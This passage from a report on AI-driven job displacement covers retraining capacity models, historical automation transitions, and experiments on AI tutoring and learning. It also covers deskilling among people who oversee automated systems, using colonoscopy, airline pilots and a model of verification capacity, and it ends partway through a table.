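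The queue can also change the clerk's decision. Suppose bookkeeping pays $42,000 and the best job available without training pays $36,000, so the course raises earnings by $6,000 a year. If bookkeepers' wages fall by 9% while the other job's pay stays the same, the gain drops to about $2,200. If the clerk also waits two years before starting, the course is worth about $22,000 instead of $72,500, even if the skill never loses value. A fairly small fall in wages has this large an effect because the gain is only the difference in pay between the two jobs.

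### How far to trust the queue model

The 8% who leave the labour force on the slower path is an input rather than a prediction, because Levy Yeyati adjusted the model to match a January 2024 US survey of displaced workers. The survey questioned people only once, so it cannot show whether those outside the labour force stayed out. Levy Yeyati used US research on extended unemployment benefits to estimate how strongly people respond when continuing to look for work becomes less worthwhile. In that research, ten extra weeks of benefits reduced the monthly chance of leaving the labour force by about half a percentage point. The 26% figure therefore depends on applying evidence from small changes in benefits to a labour market unlike any researchers have observed.

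The most important unknown is how many displaced workers the US economy could return to work each year. Nobody has measured this, so Levy Yeyati had to assume it, along with how quickly a queue slows people down. For scale, WIOA trained 37,119 displaced workers in the 2024 programme year, but most people find new work without it. The eventual 35% share of automated work is also an assumption.

The table shows how the 7.2% threshold changes under other assumptions.

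| Assumption changed | Productivity gain needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 7.2% |
| Capacity is twice as large | 3.4% |
| Capacity is half as large | 9.0% |
| Capacity grows by 5% a year | 6.5% |
| Employers eventually automate 25% of work | 3.8% |
| Employers eventually automate 45% of work | 9.9% |
| Time after leaving work is worth 30% of lost earnings, not 58% | 9.5% |
| Time after leaving work is worth 72% of lost earnings | 6.1% |

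The result has the same direction in all these tests, but its size varies greatly. If capacity is large or AI automates less work, even the middle estimate of the productivity gain (4.1%) is enough to justify the faster path. A lower threshold for the gain needed does not always mean that workers are better off. At one-sixth of the main scenario's capacity, the threshold is 7.6%, lower than at half capacity, because so many people already give up under the slower path that speeding up adds less harm.

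The model also does not account for aging, so a 60-year-old who waits three years has as much working life left as before. This may overstate what people lose by giving up after a long wait. More importantly, the model assumes that retrained workers move into a sector that automation does not reach, so nobody loses work twice. If AI later automates some of those jobs too, people will rejoin the queue, and the losses from a fast transition will be larger than the model estimates.

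### When workers run out of money

Even with unlimited training places, automation could be too fast for people who cannot afford to wait. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, model displaced workers whose earnings drop at first and later partly recover. These workers would like to borrow against their future pay, but lenders seldom allow it. Employers compare the future profits from automation with its cost and ignore that wages fall just when workers most need the money. They therefore automate faster than would be best, even for a government that cares about efficiency but not inequality.

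In the version of the model that Beraja and Zorzi fitted to US data on occupational wages since 1980, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years. The best policy extends this to 22 years with a temporary tax on automation. The tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and is close to zero by year 25. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%.

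That gain is modest, but the automation in this model is also gradual. Even Levy Yeyati's slower path takes about seven years to go from 10% to 50% of its final level. Faster automation would give workers less time to save or move, so the benefit of slowing it down could be larger. Lehr and Restrepo (2024) use imports from China and the automation of routine jobs as examples, and also find that temporary taxes can improve welfare by slowing change.

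A government could give workers money instead of slowing automation. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that it would have to give the average displaced worker about $20,000 to provide the same benefit as the tax, which would cost far more in total than the budget of Trade Adjustment Assistance. Money would help the clerk pay rent during a course, but it would not create more places. If teachers or job openings are scarce, as in Levy Yeyati's model, slowing automation would help in a way that payments would not.

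### Adjustment through new generations

Economies have often adapted to new technology partly as young people took the new jobs and older workers stayed in the old ones until they retired. This avoids much of the need for relearning, but it takes decades.

Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024), in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, compared two episodes using US census data on men. After 1900, when electricity and assembly lines spread through manufacturing, older and younger men moved into the growing occupations to a similar extent. After 1980, when computers and communications technology spread, wages rose quickly in the occupations that used them most, but those occupations' share of employment did not start growing until after 2000, and all of that growth came from younger workers.

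The difference seems to depend on how closely the new work resembled the old. Adão and colleagues found that manufacturing jobs in 1900 involved tasks fairly similar to those in the rest of the economy, while computer-intensive jobs in 1980 did not. This fits the training studies, in which age mattered less when people already knew similar work. An engineer who starts reviewing AI-written code resembles the workers of 1900, while a clerk who has to become an electrician is closer to the older workers of 1980.

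Established workers move into very different kinds of work when they have enough time. Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo (2022), in *The Human Side of Structural Transformation*, studied the movement of workers out of farming around the world. In their main analysis, of men aged 25 to 59 in 52 countries, new generations account for about 40% of that movement after adjusting for age. Most of the rest came from men leaving farming during their working lives. Porzio and colleagues also found that generations who got more schooling because of education reforms were less likely to farm, so younger workers' advantage came partly from more education.

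The closest historical parallel to the clerk is the telephone operator. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in over half of the US telephone network, usually converting a small city all at once. Because cities converted at different times, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, could compare those that had converted with those that had not. The number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80% after a city converted. Yet young women who entered the labour market later were just as likely to have a job, because secretarial and restaurant work grew.

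The existing operators did worse. Ten years later, those who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job than similar operators in cities that had not switched. Among operators of all ages who still worked, the switch pushed about one in ten into a lower-paying occupation. Age-related limits on learning are a poor explanation, since a 26-year-old can still learn to type. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest instead that the operators had spent years building skills specific to the job. Some women then also left work when they married, but the comparison with operators elsewhere should account for most of that.

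A transition much shorter than a working life leaves less room for this kind of adjustment. Suppose careers last 40 years and workers in an occupation are spread evenly across ages, so 2.5% of them retire each year. If employers stopped hiring, retirement alone would shrink the occupation by over a third in 14.6 years but by only 11% in 4.4 years. People also leave jobs for other reasons, which would help, but most of the workers in a job that disappeared within five years would still have to find other work mid-career.

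Young people need time to adjust as well. Feigenbaum and Gross note that AT&T had to plan each change to mechanical switching in advance and that newspapers reported the plans, which may have helped young women choose other careers. A student who starts a four-year degree at the beginning of a 4.4-year transition will graduate when it is nearly over, having chosen the subject before it was clear which jobs would remain. Mechanical switching affected only one industry, and offices still needed typists. AI affects many entry-level office jobs at once, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues already find the clearest employment gap among the youngest workers. Young people may therefore find it harder to move into other work than young women did in the 1920s.

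### Why retraining might keep up

The queue could be much shorter if training capacity grows. In Levy Yeyati's model, doubling capacity from the start cuts the required productivity gain by more than half, but growth of 5% a year reduces it only from 7.2% to 6.5%. At that rate, capacity would roughly double over 14.6 years but grow by only a quarter over 4.4 years. Building capacity before a wave of displacement is therefore much more useful than building it during one. How quickly capacity can grow also depends on the job. A college can enrol thousands more people in an online bookkeeping course, but nursing students need supervised practice on wards, and apprentice electricians need experienced electricians to work with.

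Shorter and cheaper courses would help individual workers. If the course in the earlier example cost $10,000 instead of $40,000, it would pay off for people of all three ages, even if the skill lost 20% of its value a year. Developers can produce teaching materials faster with AI. *AI-accelerated End-to-End Framework for Rapid Professional Upskilling*, the paper that repeats the pessimistic skill lifetime, describes a system that produced about 3,000 pages of ordered material and 530 test questions while the subject was still current. Human experts designed the outline and reviewed the results. But writing courses faster does not reduce the hours learners need for practice or get them hired.

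The best reason to expect a slower transition is that firms often take a long time to use what a technology can do. Inventors had developed mechanical telephone switches by the 1880s, but AT&T did not begin replacing its operators until the late 1910s and took decades to finish. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2023) found that almost everything else the company did depended on how it connected calls, so it could not change that task without changing other parts of the business. An insurer that automates billing may also have to change its records, complaints procedures and legal checks.

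Newer technologies have also spread slowly and unevenly across firms. Tambe (2026), in *From Mainframes to Machine Learning*, compared job advertisements with workers' résumés and found that skill shortages are high when a technology is new, lower later, and high again as it ages. Some skills in old systems may therefore stay valuable longer than their age suggests, because few new workers learn them.

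For these reasons, displacement need not double every few months just because AI time horizons do. But it would be risky to assume AI will spread as slowly as telephone switches did. Levy Yeyati points out that workplaces have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers, and many firms can use it without installing new machinery.

Adoption that is slow across the economy can still feel sudden to the people it affects. AT&T took decades to automate its network, but an operator in a small city could lose her work the day her local exchange switched over. Because adoption was gradual, she had the chance to do the same job in another city. Similarly, an insurance clerk whose job is automated can apply to other insurers until they automate too, and could use that time to retrain before more displaced workers are competing for the same openings.

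## Whether AI assistance helps or hinders adult learning

An AI tutor that answers questions at any hour could make retraining faster and cheaper. It can also do the exercises for the learner, who then finishes the course without learning the skill. Experiments have found both effects, sometimes with very similar chatbots.

### Three measures of progress

Suppose the billing clerk gets 90% of bookkeeping exercises right with a chatbot open, which measures assisted performance. An hour later, with the chatbot closed, the clerk gets 60% of similar exercises right, which measures immediate unassisted performance. Six weeks later, still without the chatbot, the clerk gets 50% right, which measures retained skill. An employer who lets bookkeepers use AI may care mostly about assisted performance, but a clerk needs retained skill to notice when the AI records a payment in the wrong account.

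Using AI can improve people's performance while they have it but worsen their performance without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students, some of whom could use GPT-4 freely while practising maths. Those students did 48% better than the comparison group during practice but 17% worse in an exam without AI.

AI companies' usage records capture only assisted work, as Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. Even millions of saved conversations can't show whether users learned anything, so the best evidence comes from experiments that take the AI away.

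### Experiments in which AI reduced learning

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people in much the same position as the software engineer. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and gave each of them up to 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks with it. Half of them, chosen at random, had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution.

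According to Anthropic's summary, the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz taken without AI immediately after the task, compared with 67% for the other group. The AI group finished the task only about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to recognise them. This is worrying for engineers whose job is now largely to find mistakes in AI-written code. However, Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told everyone to work as fast as possible, which gave people a reason to hand the work to the AI. An engineer who expected to use Trio for years might have taken more care to understand it.

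*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some participants had an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had been given the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

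Part of that gap arose because the researchers left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed weak participants from the comparison group but kept weak participants whom AI had helped. The second experiment selected people using a test beforehand instead. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Pay did not depend on correct answers in either experiment, so some people may have skipped problems because losing the assistant annoyed them. The skipping is therefore weak evidence about whether a trainee would give up on a course.

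*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) tested 124 graduates, aged 40 on average, on logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order using five rules. In the middle part of the session, two of the three groups could give up points to see where one object belonged, and one of these groups had to give up more points than the other. Between the start and the end, people who weren't offered help sped up by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, compared with 1.66 for those who had to give up more points for help and 1.32 for those who had to give up fewer.

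That order fits the idea that easy help replaces practice, but the difference between no help and cheap help was not significant by the usual standard, and all three groups were equally accurate at the end. The clearer lesson is that people's scores with help overestimated how well they would do alone. Grades for homework done with AI could overestimate students' ability in the same way.

Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, gave 120 Brazilian business students two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on an AI topic. He randomly chose half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to use AI. In a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group averaged 57.5% and the others 68.5%.

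The gap is large, but the experiment has several weaknesses. Only 85 students took the test, and nobody checked whether the comparison group had really avoided AI. Each student prepared one topic, but the test covered all the topics. Barcaui did not test the students right after the talks, so the ChatGPT group may have learned less to begin with or forgotten more. The ChatGPT group had also studied less, averaging 3.2 hours instead of 5.8.

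### Experiments in which people learned more with AI

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an experiment in which 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. This limit meant that study time could not differ much between students. Those randomly allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later.

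The gain a week later narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the immediate gain may have come from cheating, since students in the AI group more often admitted breaking the test rules. Leaving out those who admitted it cuts the immediate gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules on the later test, though, and the AI group still did better. Contractor and Reyes also found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other experiments.

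Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, tested 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 on a task closer to office work. Participants received an email from a fictional boss, worked out the cause of a business problem from several sources, and wrote a reply. Access to AI raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among less educated people and 0.83 among more educated ones.

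Everyone then answered questions about the problem without AI. People who had been given the assistant did no worse than the others, and the less educated among them did 0.17 standard deviations better, so they kept a small part of a very large gain. But the questions only tested whether people understood the business problem they had just worked on, not whether they could solve a new one, as a bookkeeper also has to do.

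Practising with AI also made people better at writing cover letters, a skill that most displaced workers need. In *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), 2,238 adults learned five principles of clear writing. Some then practised on a cover letter with an AI tool that rewrote it for them, and others practised alone. The AI group typed far less while practising, but the letters they wrote afterwards without AI were 0.38 standard deviations better. The advantage was just as large a day later. In another experiment, practice with AI improved people's writing slightly more than personal feedback from professional editors did.

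An AI model scored those letters on the same five principles that the tool applied, so people may have scored higher partly by copying the tool's style. Human readers, who compared pairs of letters, saw a smaller difference. They chose letters from the AI group 54% of the time and letters from people who had practised alone 50% of the time.

Two trials in law also suggest that AI can teach, though perhaps only some people. Autor, in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, registered a trial of an AI drafting assistant for working lawyers. Contractor and Reyes report that it improved the later unassisted work of senior lawyers but not junior ones. In a separate randomised trial, law students who used AI early in an assignment did better later without it, as the researcher Daniel Schwarcz explains in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*

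The table shows the effect of AI on unassisted performance in the main experiments, in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Straight afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | −0.74 | Not tested |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | −0.20 | Not tested |
| Cruces and colleagues, less educated adults | +0.17 | Not tested |
| Contractor and Reyes | +0.28 | +0.21 after a week |
| Lira and colleagues, first writing experiment | +0.38 | +0.41 after a day |
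| Barcaui | Not tested | −0.68 after 45 days |

All these comparisons used random assignment, although Barcaui's is weaker because many students missed the test. The timing of the tests doesn't explain the disagreement, because immediate tests showed both gains and losses.

### AI systems that teach

A general chatbot gives an answer when someone asks for one, while developers can instruct an AI tutor to plan lessons, set problems and respond to mistakes. The largest trial with adults is *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026). Its 2,383 participants, mostly students, took a practice test for the GRE, an American exam for admission to postgraduate courses. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with an expert human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos, before taking a second test.

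AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did, or up to two extra correct answers out of 27. Human tutors did 0.6 points better than AI tutors, and Northcutt and colleagues judged the two equivalent using a statistical test. The cheapest AI tutor cost 7 cents a session, compared with a typical $75 an hour for a human tutor. Nobody in the trial spent the hour studying alone, so some of the gain may have come from an hour of practice rather than from the tutor. The second test also followed immediately, so the trial did not measure retained skill.

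Trials in British schools support the same conclusion but provide little evidence about adults. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025), 165 pupils learned at least as much from an AI maths tutor as from human tutors, though a person checked every message before the pupil saw it. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), pupils with an AI science tutor scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than pupils who revised as usual, but 31% of the pupils missed the final test.

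### How much of the thinking the learner keeps

The most popular explanation for the mixed results is that people learn only if they do the thinking themselves instead of leaving it to AI. The best randomised evidence for this comes from Bastani's trial, in which a second group of students used the same GPT-4 model, but the model was instructed to give hints instead of solutions. According to Fan, these students did 127% better than the comparison group during practice, and their exam scores showed no detectable loss. In another randomised trial that Fan describes, 968 people practised empathic conversation with feedback from AI and improved by about one standard deviation on most measures.

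Most of the other supporting evidence comes from how people chose to use AI. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers in their study and sorted those who had AI into six groups.

| How programmers used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
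| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Programmers who asked the AI only about concepts scored almost as well as the group without AI. But they chose to work that way, so they may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio.

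Liu and colleagues' second experiment shows how misleading such comparisons can be. People who said they mainly asked the assistant for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints and 89% for the 37 people who said they had not used it. Yet those 37 had practised in much the same way as the comparison group, which solved only 77%. The best explanation for this 12-point gap is that people who choose not to use an available assistant are unusually able or determined. Similar differences between people could also explain the 11-point gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers. The groups had similar scores on the test beforehand, but it had only three easy problems and would have missed many differences in ability.

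Other experiments have the same limitation. Contractor and Reyes found that gains lasted among students who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them, but the second group probably had fewer than ten people. Cruces and colleagues found that heavy AI use was associated with better answers afterwards only among people who also put sustained effort into the task. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), adults who explained their reasoning to an AI assistant while solving board-game puzzles later played better alone, and those who asked it for the solution played worse. The findings are consistent, but people who think harder may learn more whether or not they use AI.

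Lira's experiments cast serious doubt on the idea that only effort matters for learning. In one, some people did not practise and only looked at a letter that AI had rewritten. They improved as much as those who practised with the AI tool, and more than those who practised alone.

Lira and colleagues suggest that AI can reduce effort while making the remaining effort more productive. In simplified form,

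learning = effort × learning per unit of effort

If hours are a fair measure of effort, Barcaui's ChatGPT group would have needed to learn 81% more per hour to match students who studied for 5.8 hours. Contractor and Reyes's students had the same amount of time with or without AI, so even a small increase in learning per minute could put the AI group ahead. People who practised writing cover letters on their own learned almost nothing, so Lira's AI group lost very little learning by typing less.

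Whether AI helps probably also depends on the kind of skill. The principles behind a good cover letter are visible in the letter, so a reader can copy them. Finished code doesn't show the errors its author corrected along the way, and people who have never encountered those errors find them harder to recognise. A learner can therefore safely let AI do the parts of an exercise that teach little, but has to do the part that builds the skill.

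### Learning a trade with an AI tutor

For the clerk on a bookkeeping course, these results favour trying each exercise before asking for help. If the accounts don't balance, the clerk could tell the tutor where the error seems to be and ask for a hint. If the chatbot corrected the accounts instead, the total would be right but the clerk would miss the practice in finding errors. The clerk could then do a similar exercise the next day without the chatbot, because a score with AI is a poor guide to what someone can do alone. Nobody has tested this routine on a bookkeeping course, but it would take little effort to try.

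Starting from a worked example makes more sense when the clerk doesn't yet know what a good result looks like. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which feedback that told them what to change led to far more revision than prompts to reflect on their work. A beginner who has never seen a balanced set of accounts may make no progress with a tutor that only asks questions.

Lost wages are the main cost of a long course, and a cheap AI tutor does little to reduce them unless it also shortens the time a trainee needs to reach the standard for the job. None of these experiments measured whether it does. The benefit may be larger for someone who keeps working and studies in the evenings, since an AI tutor is available late at night and can go at the learner's pace.

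### Evidence that is still missing

Most participants used AI for an hour or less, while a retraining course lasts months. Over that time, small losses could build up, or learners could notice that they rely on AI too much and change their habits. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* followed a maths platform for eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. Fan reports that students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and did worse on later tests when supervised but better when unsupervised. This pattern would be expected if more students were getting answers from AI, but the study could not observe who used it.

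There is also a gap in the evidence on older learners. Lira and colleagues included people in their nineties and found no difference in the benefit by age, but their participants averaged about 40 and learned one short skill. Cruces and colleagues recruited nobody over 45. AI explanations might help older people more by reducing the demands on working memory, or older people might hand over more of the work to AI because learning takes them longer. No experiment reviewed here tests either possibility on a course like the clerk's.

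None of these trials followed displaced workers into new jobs either. A college could fill much of the gap by randomly assigning bookkeeping students to study with a chatbot that answers anything, with the same chatbot instructed to teach, or without AI. It would need to test all three groups without AI at the end of the course and six months later, then compare their earnings.

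## How people who oversee AI keep or lose the skill to check it

People who learned a skill without AI can still lose it once a machine takes over the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). A company automates the routine part of a job and keeps a human operator for the rare cases the machine cannot handle. But the operator loses practice as the machine does more of the routine work, and so becomes less prepared for those cases, which are often harder than anything in the old routine. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the same thing is now happening to people who supervise AI agents.

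Suppose an automated checker scans an AI agent's code before a software engineer reviews it, and the engineer looks closely only at the changes the checker flags. If the checker breaks down, or the agent starts making a kind of mistake the checker does not cover, the engineer has to find the errors alone after a year or more with little practice.

### Three reasons an overseer misses an error

An overseer who still has the skill to catch an error may miss it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. For example, an engineer may be able to find a bug but not look for it because an automated checker has marked the code as safe.

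Overseers can also lose situation awareness, which means they no longer know what the system is doing. If an agent makes forty changes overnight and the service crashes at 2 a.m., the engineer may be able to fix the fault but have no idea where to start. This differs from deskilling, in which an engineer has all the information and looks carefully but still does not recognise the bug.

These problems need different remedies. A good summary of the night's changes could restore situation awareness in minutes, while a lost skill may take months of practice to recover. Practice does little to reduce automation bias. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a review which found that experts are prone to it too and that neither training nor instructions had prevented it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which wrong advice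 from an AI model misled even doctors who had been trained in AI literacy.

AI agents are especially hard to keep track of because they produce plans and intermediate steps faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues report that users who must approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they are approving. Experienced developers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its automated tests. A manager who sees a reviewer miss a bug therefore cannot tell from that alone whether the reviewer needs more practice, better information or more reason to doubt the machine.

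### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera on a flexible tube to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and remove them. The share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality. AI systems help by marking anything on the screen that looks like a growth. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it.

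*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examines how doctors who use AI perform when it is off. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. The study covers 1,443 examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

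The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. Chance is unlikely to explain this fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), which remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

A change in the mix of patients is a more plausible explanation. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with AI. People from the waiting list may have differed from earlier patients in ways that age and sex do not capture. The researchers also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find.

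Another reason for doubt is that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI, because exposure to it had made the doctors worse in the comparison examinations. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection rates would have fallen both with and without AI. The gap between 25.3% and 28.4% could also be due to chance.

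The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, of 12.1 and 8.4 points. The gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique concludes in UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* that the best doctors may be at the greatest risk. That is possible, but a centre that has an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three anyway. Siddique also points out that doctors did not find fewer cancers (six before and eight after), probably because cancers are easier to see than small growths.

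Even if the fall is real, it may reflect a shift in attention rather than deskilling in the usual sense. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may have focused more on parts of the job the AI does not do, such as exposing the whole bowel wall to the camera. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. In reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

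### Lost skill or a habit of relying on AI

Two other studies found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

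*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 matched examinations without it over three years at a single Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part.

| Study | When doctors worked without AI | Change in unassisted detection |
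|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | On days with the AI off, while using it on others | 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | After the AI was gone | 28.3% to 27.2%, not significant |
| Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced doctors | After the AI was gone | 31.9% to 36.3%, not significant |
| Okumura and colleagues | In rooms without AI, over three years | No decline |

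The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is imprecise. It is consistent with a true rate after AI of about 23% to 31%, so a fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

The Japanese study is reassuring because it lasted so long, but its length is also a weakness. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that the study included no beginners and that some of the researchers had helped develop the AI system.

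The published letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) discusses the Japanese data, in which doctors without AI found more large adenomas and found invasive cancer more than twice as often. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. But nobody randomly assigned patients to rooms with or without AI, so people with more serious disease may have ended up in rooms without it despite the matching. Either way, a stable adenoma detection rate does not guarantee that doctors are finding the growths that matter most.

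Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. A doctor with 28 years of experience probably wouldn't forget within three months what an adenoma looks like, but their habits could change that quickly. In an eye-tracking experiment that both Budzyń and Zhou cite, people's eyes moved less across colonoscopy videos when AI was on, perhaps because they were waiting for it to mark something.

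Even a temporary effect matters to overseers, because a checking tool usually fails while people are in the habit of using it. But the harm does not always outweigh the tool's benefit. If AI raises detection by 8 percentage points when it is on and lowers it by 6 when it is off, doctors find adenomas in more patients overall than they would without AI, as long as it is on for at least 43% of examinations. This calculation is rough because the two figures come from different studies.

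### What airline pilots forget

Pilots have worked with automation much longer than doctors have worked with AI. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

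The 16 pilots had largely kept their ability to control the aircraft by hand. They mostly held their assigned course, speed and altitude, although only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that tells pilots how to steer switched off.

The pilots had much more trouble with the mental work that a flight computer normally does. When they had to navigate without it, only one completed the arrival, the approach and an aborted landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point where they had to abandon the landing, and three descended below the published minimum altitude.

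Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail without the usual warnings. All 16 pilots noticed a problem with the altimeter, but 12 followed it anyway until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading failed, 15 let the aircraft get close enough to a stall to set off the alarm.

During the flights, the researchers regularly asked pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall alarms (0.76). Casner and colleagues think that pilots may keep their mental skills if they follow along while the computer flies. But a pilot who daydreams may simply have lost track of the flight that day, which is a failure of situation awareness rather than skill. The researchers also had not tested the same pilots earlier, so they could not show that anyone's skills had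 declined. The best support comes from a 1971 experiment they describe, in which newly trained pilots stopped flying for four months. Their mental skills declined significantly, but their control of the aircraft did not.

In 2016, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann tested how well 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Gan and Gan report that recent practice predicted the pilots' performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. This seems to conflict with Casner's finding that hand control survives without practice, but Casner counted only large deviations, such as more than 10 knots or 300 feet, and would have missed a modest loss of precision. Haslbeck and Hoermann did not assign pilots to practise, so those who flew by hand more often may have done so because they were good at it.

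Overseeing an AI system is almost entirely mental work. The engineer has to remember what the agent has done, notice when something does not fit and work out why. If overseers are like the pilots, they are likely to lose the skills they need most.

More practice helps only if it is the right kind. Pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better when the instruments failed, possibly because their training repeated a few familiar failures.

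### Why a better checker can leave people less prepared

Verification capacity is the ability of an organisation's people to detect a given kind of error without an automated checker. Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of how much of this capacity an organisation would choose to keep. Maintaining skill costs money, because staff have to train, or do by hand some of the work that a machine could do faster. Skilled staff catch errors that the checker misses, and they can take over when it fails. A better checker leaves fewer errors for them to catch while it works, so the organisation has less reason to pay for their practice.

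In the model, the chance of detecting an error is

Φ(√(0.25 + K + G) − 1.645)

Here *K* is the skill of the staff, and *G* is the information the checker adds, which falls to zero when the checker fails. The 0.25 represents what people could detect without training for the task, and Φ is the standard bell curve. The 1.645 comes from allowing reviewers to reject 5% of correct work by mistake. Without a limit, they could catch every error by rejecting everything.

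Under the formula, raising the organisation's skill from 2 to 3 increases detection from 44% to 56% with no checker, and from 68% to 76% with the weakest checker in the model (*G* = 2.25). With the strongest (*G* = 16), detection rises only from 99.6% to 99.7%, which is hardly worth paying for.

Gan and Gan then calculated how much skill an organisation would keep after a long period without failures if it minimised the combined cost of errors and training.

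| Checker | Skill kept | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
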